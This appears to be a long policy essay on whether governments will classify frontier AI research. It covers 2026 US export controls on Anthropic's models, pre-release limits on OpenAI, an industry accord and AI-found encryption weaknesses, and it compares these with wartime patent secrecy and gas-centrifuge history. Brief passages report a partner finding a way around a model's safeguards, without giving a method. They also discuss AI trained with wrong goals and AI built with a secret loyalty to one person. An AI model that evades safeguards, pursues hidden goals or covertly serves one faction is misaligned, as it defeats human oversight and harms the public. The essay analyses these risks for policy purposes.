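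The two sides gave very different reasons for the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the method gave users something close to a working cyberweapon. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said they turned to export law only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor weaknesses. It said the government had known of these weaknesses before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

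Outsiders can't settle this, because the government has not published its evidence. Rozenshtein mentions that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which counts against the official account. If the ability itself were the danger, officials would presumably worry about those models too. Sacks could answer that only Anthropic had refused to act. But the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company.

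The legal theory started from American export law, which covers technology as well as goods and treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rule-making, by sending an "is informed" letter. It had done this fairly often to stop sales of chip technology to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To cover Anthropic's customers, he also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export.

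That last step is the weakest. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the law did not yet cover it. Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend legally, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued to have the order set aside.

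The government soon began to relent. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 became available again around the start of July. By 10 July, when Axios published *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the government's approval for wide release.

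Nothing about the two models became a state secret. The law did not bar Americans from using them, and Anthropic's American staff could keep improving them. Yet the company temporarily lost all sales of its best products, while classifying only the weights could in principle have left those sales unaffected. Export control is therefore lighter than classification in the legal status it gives to information, but not always in its effect on the business.

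### Requests that companies could hardly refuse

While Anthropic was negotiating, officials asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and Sam Altman announced the limited release on 26 June, calling it "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for release to everyone.

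No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that said no. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export order worked as a threat to every other developer, and that the framework has been voluntary "in name only" ever since. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, also argues that the June order set up an involuntary approval system from the day Trump signed it.

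This view is probably right about the summer of 2026. A company with billions of dollars at stake will treat a request as an order if it thinks refusal could close its business for weeks. The view also helps explain why officials might see little need for classification. If officials can hold back a model with a phone call, they don't have to give thousands of people clearances.

The restrictions also met resistance within the president's circle. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warning that the country departs from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". People who expect lighter controls would predict this kind of resistance. A few weeks of limited access to two companies' models were enough to provoke it, and classification would be far more disruptive.

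### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration's public policy moved back toward lighter controls. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement.

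The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as allowing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January.

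On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. (A few days earlier, he had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the government should play. They must also review how agencies learn of hacks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under powers the government already has.

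Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to disclose information to investors. Audits and board committees like those in the accord are familiar tools in that line of work. His appointment could still suggest that secrecy is coming, since the intelligence agencies run on classified information, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the appointment as having a strong national-security focus. By mid-October the Force had formally adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and had told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Such reporting belongs to the visibility stage.

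### The encryption discoveries

Events in December were a harder test of the view because they concerned research rather than a product release. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Officials did not describe the discoveries, and an official who spoke to reporters for the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* would not name the companies.

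Four days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. These conversations had been going on since the summer, and nobody leaked them for months.

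On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the White House publicised the statement. These look like the kind of findings officials would be most likely to classify, because a mathematical weakness in encryption is short, easy to copy and useful to anyone who learns it. Officials instead made a request, much as their predecessors did with the centrifuge companies in the 1960s, and the companies kept the details to themselves while remaining free to speak.

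The arrangement depended on a small number of cooperative companies. Two of them found weaknesses independently, so others may well do the same. The next team could be at a university or at a company with no government contracts to protect, and American officials could not rely on the same quiet conversations with such a team. If it wanted to publish, they would have to persuade it not to, go to court or let it publish.

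VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". It doesn't identify the models or the people who described the process, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, the September accord gave a misleading picture of how much the government was leaving to the companies.

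### What is secret so far

By early December 2026, the government had classified both the benchmark for hacking abilities and the thresholds for flagging models. It could also classify any analysis the NSA has produced of the encryption discoveries, since that analysis is the government's own information.

Other information was withheld without being classified. The government did not publish the framework, and CAISI's assessments stopped appearing. The Commerce Department does not usually publish "is informed" letters, though by the end of June lawyers were analysing the grounds given in the one sent to Anthropic. The companies chose to withhold the details of their encryption work. None of this required a state secrets law, and officials or companies could reverse it quickly.

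The government has kept its own measurements of AI models secret, but no public evidence suggests that it has classified any developer's training methods, the weights of any model on general sale, or any company's research programme. Engineers without clearances still build these models, and the public still buys access to them.

### Substitute or first step

This record supports two different expectations. The first is that governments will use lighter controls instead of classification. Officials faced several scares in 2026 and each time chose something milder, which mostly worked. Anthropic's models went offline within hours, OpenAI limited its launch when asked, and the developers kept the encryption work quiet for months. Officials then loosened the restrictions on both companies' models within about four weeks. A government moving toward classifying the industry would have had little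 reason to keep choosing milder measures and then relax them.

The same measures can instead be read as preparation for firmer control. The NSA now decides which models are dangerous, and the framework reportedly gives companies practice at restricting their own staff's access to models. In a June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly and to build high-security computing facilities for future ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that no company may disable or modify a system the armed forces depend on without prior approval. The NSA already uses versions of Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These steps move the country towards the military dependence that The Cairo Review lists as a trigger for firmer control. Export law also offers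 a precedent, since Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that "is informed" letters often come before broader public restrictions.

The second reading is right that classification would now be easier to carry out than it was in 2025. But that does not give officials a reason to use it, and the letter to Anthropic led to exemptions rather than a general rule. Governments could also strengthen control through a licensing law, without making any research secret. The critics of the June order mostly asked Congress for a public system with clear standards. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. A licensing law of that kind would be stronger than anything the administration tried in 2026.

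Whether lighter controls remain sufficient depends on what officials fear. Export licences, early testing and staged releases apply to a model that somebody wants to sell or share, so they work reasonably well against a product that is too good at hacking. They do little to contain a method or a mathematical result, which can spread before there is any product to license. The view that governments will rely on lighter controls is therefore more convincing for models than for discoveries, and the encryption episode is better evidence of where it might fail than the export order is.

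The Super Intelligence Force's report is due in February 2027. If it recommends clearances for researchers who do no government work, or a power to stop them from publishing, the administration will have moved beyond lighter controls. A recommendation to put the accord's audits into law would suggest that the administration still favors lighter controls.

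## The view that classification would do more harm than good

Many opponents of classification agree that frontier AI is dangerous. They think secrecy would make AI harder to oversee and mistakes in developing it more likely, give a few people too much power, or frighten rival states into racing or attacking. These are arguments about what governments should do, and officials could accept all of them and still classify AI research.

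### The secrecy companies already practise

Frontier AI companies gave up open science some time ago, so the fair comparison is between classification and the secrecy that companies choose for themselves. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued early in the company's life that it should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. He worried that someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment.

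A study of Anthropic's research is a good example of company secrecy. In the autumn of 2026, the company invited METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to study how fast its research was speeding up. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, as the blogger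 Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

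Outsiders do miss things when information is withheld. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

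If this research had been classified, METR's staff would have needed clearances, and a government official would have decided what they could publish. They might not have been allowed to say that anything had been left out. An Anthropic employee who leaked the evidence would have risked going to prison as well as losing their job. But METR saw this material only because Anthropic gave it access, and another company could have refused. A government that classified the work could send in its own inspectors without the company's consent. Classification could therefore increase scrutiny by officials but greatly reduce it by everyone else.

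### Oversight

The best-developed argument about oversight comes from critics of the classified tests under the June 2026 executive order. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. Hickok also sees no way for the public to obtain the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. By contrast, drug and car regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can examine later. A small AI company or an academic cannot find out what the government's threshold for hacking ability is, or whether officials apply it consistently. With a published standard, outsiders could have judged whether the June export order against Anthropic was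 a response to a danger or a punishment.

Secret testing can also go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Iris Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Officials can answer that publishing the tests would help the people they are worried about, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to work out which attacks the US government can and can't detect. Hickok accepts this. The columnist at Semafor adds that an early look at new models could help the government's own hackers, a use it would want to keep secret anyway. Classification also doesn't shut out the other branches entirely, since members of Congress can receive secret briefings and judges can examine secret evidence in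 private.

That answer justifies hiding the test, but not the rest of the review process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a comparison with export rules. For decades the government published the encryption strength or computer performance at which a company needed a licence, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would keep specific technical findings secret and publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, along with yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Liu would bring in assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from developers, though using them would add time and cost. The European Union already sets out its powers publicly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think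 tank RUSI, notes that a published law allows the EU's AI Office to demand access to models.

Reforms like these would answer most of the objection to a small classified core, because officials can publish a threshold without revealing the test. Outsiders can't judge a training method without knowing what it is, so the reforms would help much less if the government classified research.

### Safety

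Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy would leave too few people looking for faults. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 AI Futures Project post, he guessed that a new frontier ability usually exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He expected the gap to widen because companies would fear a public backlash and because AI would do more of the research, so fewer people would need to know.

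A few dozen people would then have to work out whether an AI more capable than themselves really had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals that the people in charge believe to be safe. He compares this with Manhattan Project physicists wondering whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could at least do calculations using the laws of physics, but nobody has equivalent laws for predicting what goals a neural network will end up with.

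Kokotajlo wants companies to publish test scores for their best internal models and explain publicly why they think those models are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models, but not to the weights. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That range is too wide to show more than that he expects a large increase, and many of the researchers would no doubt repeat one another's work. But even a few hundred people with no stake in the company's success might notice a problem that a tired internal team had rationalized away.

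The best reply is that openness also helps rivals, which is McCandlish's reason for the redactions. If a competitor learns that a method works, it can go faster, and everyone has less time to find faults. Kokotajlo used to believe something similar, but he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening by spying. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

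That answer applies better to China than to anyone else. A small company or a university has no intelligence service, so it might well learn something from publication. A lot depends on whether developers can describe a system's faults without revealing how they built it. Kokotajlo thinks safety arguments mostly wouldn't help a rival go faster. METR, however, found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

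Kokotajlo also writes mainly about companies, with the White House as a partner, so much of his argument applies whether or not a government classifies anything. Classification would make the problem harder to reverse, because a contractor doing secret work needs permission to bring in outside researchers, while a worried company can invite them whenever it wants. A government could reduce the harm by giving security clearances to several hundred independent experts, but only if it valued their criticism enough to accept the extra risk of leaks.

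### Concentrated power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for the research nonprofit Forethought, concludes that merging the AGI efforts of the United States and its allies would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Hadshar and Davidson say they are very uncertain about this conclusion.

Competing developers limit each other's power. They employ people with the skill and the motive to expose a rival's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems, or customers will go elsewhere, so the rest of society gets powerful AI too. A single project could keep its best models for itself. Its insiders could also more easily build in a secret loyalty, so that the AI appears to serve everyone but obeys a particular person. At worst, a small group could use such a system to take over the country permanently.

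Hadshar and Davidson consider whether good design could prevent this. The project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt the models and sell them. They doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly has no competitors forcing it to share its models and could change its policy. They also say they could be wrong if only a single project could protect its weights well enough, or if regulation would fail to stop competing companies from cutting corners.

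Secrecy weakens the courts and laws that Aschenbrenner trusts to restrain the officials who would hold this power, because citizens can hardly sue over a programme that nobody is allowed to describe. Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a government and its only AI project would become too closely tied to check each other.

However, their argument is about merging the projects, and classification doesn't require a merger. Classifying the work of several competing companies would leave some of the protection in place. But it would still stop most rival engineers from examining one another's systems and let officials decide who could work in the industry, since losing a clearance would end a person's career.

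### Provocation

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes an American project to build it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed country, Chinese leaders would see an American attempt to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack the data centres before the project finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

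Better security doesn't solve this. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the results and keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. China might hold off if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. It might also hold off if it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The remaining possibility is that the United States could hide its progress, which Katzke and Futerman, like Harris and Harris, think is unlikely because the project would be so large.

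They prefer mutual restraint and illustrate why with a game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country does best by holding back if the other will, and by racing if the other will race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Suppose a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections would not have to be close to perfect.

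The result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at only 2. An official who valued it at 12 would race whatever the other country did. Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by arguing that even the winner would face a serious risk of war, of losing control of the AI, or of losing democracy at home. Anyone who thinks these risks are small, as Aschenbrenner probably does, will reject the game.

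The game suggests a specific harm from secrecy. A rival could see the data centres from space and be alarmed by them, but classification would hide the reassuring details of what the Americans were training in them and what limits they had accepted.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can already disable each other's AI projects. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was written.) A rival could bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, hack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying data centres would not help much, since construction could take three to five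 times as long and saboteurs could strike during the work.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to protect weights and research ideas from terrorists and disloyal staff, but they object to security tight enough to keep out a superpower. They call it "ineffective, self-destructive" and likely to increase the risk of sabotage. Such security would take years to build and would drive away many foreign researchers. They also want rivals to be able to inspect data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. Classifying commercial research would make these inspections much harder to arrange.

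There are two good replies. The first is that a threat to attack an American data centre may not be believable, because an attack could start a war with a nuclear power. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes the scheme would need before it could deter anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, cites him among those with different views. The second reply is that American companies already say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. If the ability itself frightens Beijing, classifying it may not add much to that fear. A sudden move into secrecy might still look like preparation for military use, and Hadshar and Davidson think a merged American project would probably lead China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights.

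The provocation argument applies mostly to classification intended to win an AI race. It is weak against classifying only the few methods most useful to terrorists, because that would give China no reason to bomb a data centre.

### Which harms officials would weigh

Officials get blamed for leaks but rarely for faults that outsiders would have found if allowed to look. The arguments about oversight and safety are therefore better as advice on what governments should do than as predictions of what they will do. Hickok, De Mooy and Liu published their criticisms between June and October 2026, but the White House still kept its testing framework private.

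The oversight argument has a better chance in Congress, which would probably have to pass a law before anyone could classify AI research in general. That vote would partly decide how much legislators could find out about the research. De Mooy mentions a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of serious AI incidents, so at least some legislators want to know more. But Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act, and secret briefings for a few members might satisfy the rest.

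Concentrated power is the harm least likely to deter the people in charge from classifying AI development, because they would hold that power. Their political opponents might take the harm more seriously, as might executives who expected to lose control of their companies.

Defence officials are used to thinking about how a rival will respond, so they would probably pay attention to the risk of provocation. But officials who expect China to sabotage an AI project could easily decide to guard it more closely and tell fewer people where it is. Hendrycks and his co-authors would call that a mistake, but it is a natural one for a security agency to make.

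None of the four arguments is about money, which seems to have mattered more than they did when the administration loosened its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. If governments do leave commercial research unclassified, they will probably do so more to protect sales and investment than to prevent any of the harms described here.

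## What happened when governments classified commercial technology before

Since 1940, the US government has kept thousands of private inventions secret, along with several lines of research that companies hoped to turn into civilian products. It did this mainly in wartime or when a technology might help someone build a nuclear weapon. It also tried to restrict academic research on cryptography, but largely failed.

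### Physicists and patents in wartime

Scientists imposed the first nuclear secrecy on themselves. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. Many resisted withholding results because their field had depended on open exchange for decades. But in April 1940, more than two years before the Manhattan Project brought in government secrecy, American scientists agreed not to publish papers that might help Germany. The results they withheld that year included a graphite measurement that might have rescued the German reactor programme.

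When physicists stopped publishing on fission, their silence alerted the Soviet Union. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes how a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through American and British journals early in 1942 and found nothing on fission. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading physicists no longer appeared in them. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a uranium bomb. That October another physicist, Igor Kurchatov, agreed to lead a Soviet project. AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so a rival would learn less from missing papers today. It might still learn a lot if a few dozen well-known researchers dropped out of public view at once.

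During World War II the government also kept companies' inventions secret. A law of July 1940, a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act, let the patent office issue secrecy orders. Staff from four agencies reviewed the applications, and the office issued an order whenever any one of them recommended it. Applicants could not appeal, and they could face two years in prison for disclosing the invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) puts the total at about 11,200 orders, on inventions including radar and synthetic materials. That was about one in every 25 applications, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

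The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, which gave Gross a rare chance to study their effects. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in wartime agencies' records and combined them with data on nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret. Firms that had received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest among firms outside the government's war research and weaker among large firms.

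Later inventors were also less likely to cite these firms' patents if they had been secret for a long time. Gross attributes this to a missing generation of inventions that would have built on them. As one measure of the difference, ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of his study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross also found that secrecy temporarily kept the chemical company Du Pont from selling some of its inventions.

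The wartime policy of keeping some patents secret seems to have worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war was over. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, though it doesn't show what foreign spies knew. Inventors bore much of the cost. By 1980 they had filed only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders the military's patent board had requested, and the Defense Department had denied ten of them.

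The lasting change in what firms chose to work on is the finding most relevant to AI, because an AI developer that expected officials to take over one kind of result might well invest in another.

### Gas centrifuges

Uranium for reactors and bombs needs a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant connects thousands in a "cascade". Engineers can make reactor fuel with a cascade and then rearrange its pipes to make bomb material.

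The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Captured German and Austrian scientists solved many of the problems while working for the Soviet Union. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later repeated his work at the University of Virginia for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. By 1960, West German universities and companies were developing centrifuges openly, and so were the Dutch. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to do unclassified work in the United States.

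A study that Union Carbide wrote for the AEC in February 1960 alarmed officials by concluding that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The plant would fit into a modest building and need only four megawatts of electricity, while the usual enrichment method needed hundreds or even thousands. The AEC already had the legal power to classify its own research, but that would achieve little if others kept publishing. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a warning from an AEC official, Algie Wells, that open German work could undo any American classification.

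In July 1960 the United States sent a team to Bonn, The Hague and London. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that the Germans, who had promised not to possess nuclear weapons, worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. They also worried that German companies might demand compensation, or suspect Washington of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. Bonn said its law would not let it classify the work if British or Dutch research stayed open. But the British had already classified theirs, and the Germans and then the Dutch agreed to do the same. By early 1961 the four governments had an unwritten "gentleman's agreement".

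The talks leaked almost at once. A trade publication reported them that summer, and on 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about the centrifuge, so the effort to hide the technology ended up publicizing how promising it was.

John McCone, who chaired the AEC, told a congressional committee that getting the secret under control might be almost impossible, but that it was "worth trying". The Soviet Union already had the technology, and British experts thought that published work was enough for someone to build an inefficient plant. The four governments therefore aimed to protect new improvements. *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that the enrichment capacity of a centrifuge rose about 77-fold between 1961 and 1967, from 0.39 to 30 units a year.

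In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to build a small plant that could supply a weapon, and how much it would help them to know about American work.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
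| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, secrecy delayed an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two. The numbers are rough, as the change between 1960 and 1964 shows. Union Carbide's experience suggests that a good design saves a great deal of time. Starting from the Soviet design, a team of at most 15 people had a cascade running within 15 months. But this also means a country that obtained a good design would need very few people to use it.

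In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. The plant belonged to Urenco, a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium commercially. Pakistan still had to buy equipment through secret networks, but it had its own enrichment plant within a few years. Khan's organisation later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

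The secret had lasted about 15 years. It is hard to know how much of that time was due to classification, since other countries might not have wanted centrifuges or been able to afford them. The United States had limited its own risk by clearing few people. Burr puts the number at about 600 through 1966, compared with some 20,000 for the older enrichment method and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. This limit did not prevent a theft from an ally whose plant was by then producing for the market.

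### American companies and the centrifuge

The AEC also found it surprisingly difficult to deal with private research at home. From April 1961, its rules required permits for private centrifuge work, even if a company wanted no government data. In return for a permit, a company had to share its technical results and let the government use its inventions. Officials did not want to ban the research outright, because European companies were ahead and the US government hoped to win the world market in nuclear technology.

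By 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's contractors had overtaken private industry in centrifuge work. AEC staff proposed cutting companies off from government centrifuge data, and in 1965 the AEC restricted their access to its latest findings. A planned regulation on privately generated secrets would have let companies continue with their own ideas, but Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress had given the AEC the power to regulate such secrets. When the AEC published a draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called it unconstitutional. The commissioners considered another version in January 1969, sent the legal questions out for further study, and never issued the rule.

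The planned regulation would have allowed private centrifuge research to continue. The four companies that stopped their research did so because officials asked them to. The AEC was not sure it could have ordered them to stop, even under the Atomic Energy Act.

### Laser fusion and SILEX

The AEC treated KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to generate power from nuclear fusion, more harshly. In the late 1960s its consultant Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated that a laser could compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fused. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein, says officials ordered Brueckner and the company's founder, Kip Siegel, to stop work in October 1969 because the idea was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb. Officials suspected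 Brueckner of trying to profit from what he had learned in his earlier weapons work for the government, and at one point threatened him with jail. Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, had secretly been working on laser fusion since 1960.

The AEC eventually let KMS go ahead. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the AEC handled this kind of private research through contracts under which it paid nothing. The company accepted the government's secrecy rules, and the AEC no longer had to prove that the law applied to private ideas.

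In May 1972 the government allowed John Nuckolls, Livermore's leading laser fusion researcher, to discuss the subject in public, and he published a paper in *Nature* that September. KMS lost most of its lead because any competitor could now read the basic idea. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled being upset that Nuckolls could publish things he had been unable to say. He also thought the AEC had been fair and had delayed KMS by only a few months, although Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

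KMS's business was probably not viable even without secrecy. The company had underestimated the laser energy it needed by a factor of about a thousand, and nobody could have built a working reactor with 1970s lasers. But it also had to compete with a government laboratory while the government decided what each could publish. An AI company would face the same difficulty if officials classified its methods and shared them with a national laboratory or a favoured contractor.

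Also in 1972, the AEC issued a public notice to "any person" working on isotope separation, the general name for processes such as uranium enrichment. Anyone who demonstrated a process had to tell the AEC, so that it could advise them on what was classified. The Federation of American Scientists reported this after wrongly describing a later case as the only time the government had classified private nuclear research. An Energy Department official corrected it, saying the department had a long history of approaching private researchers. Under a rule like this, people can begin research freely and learn that they may not talk about it only after they succeed, when everyone on the team already knows the result.

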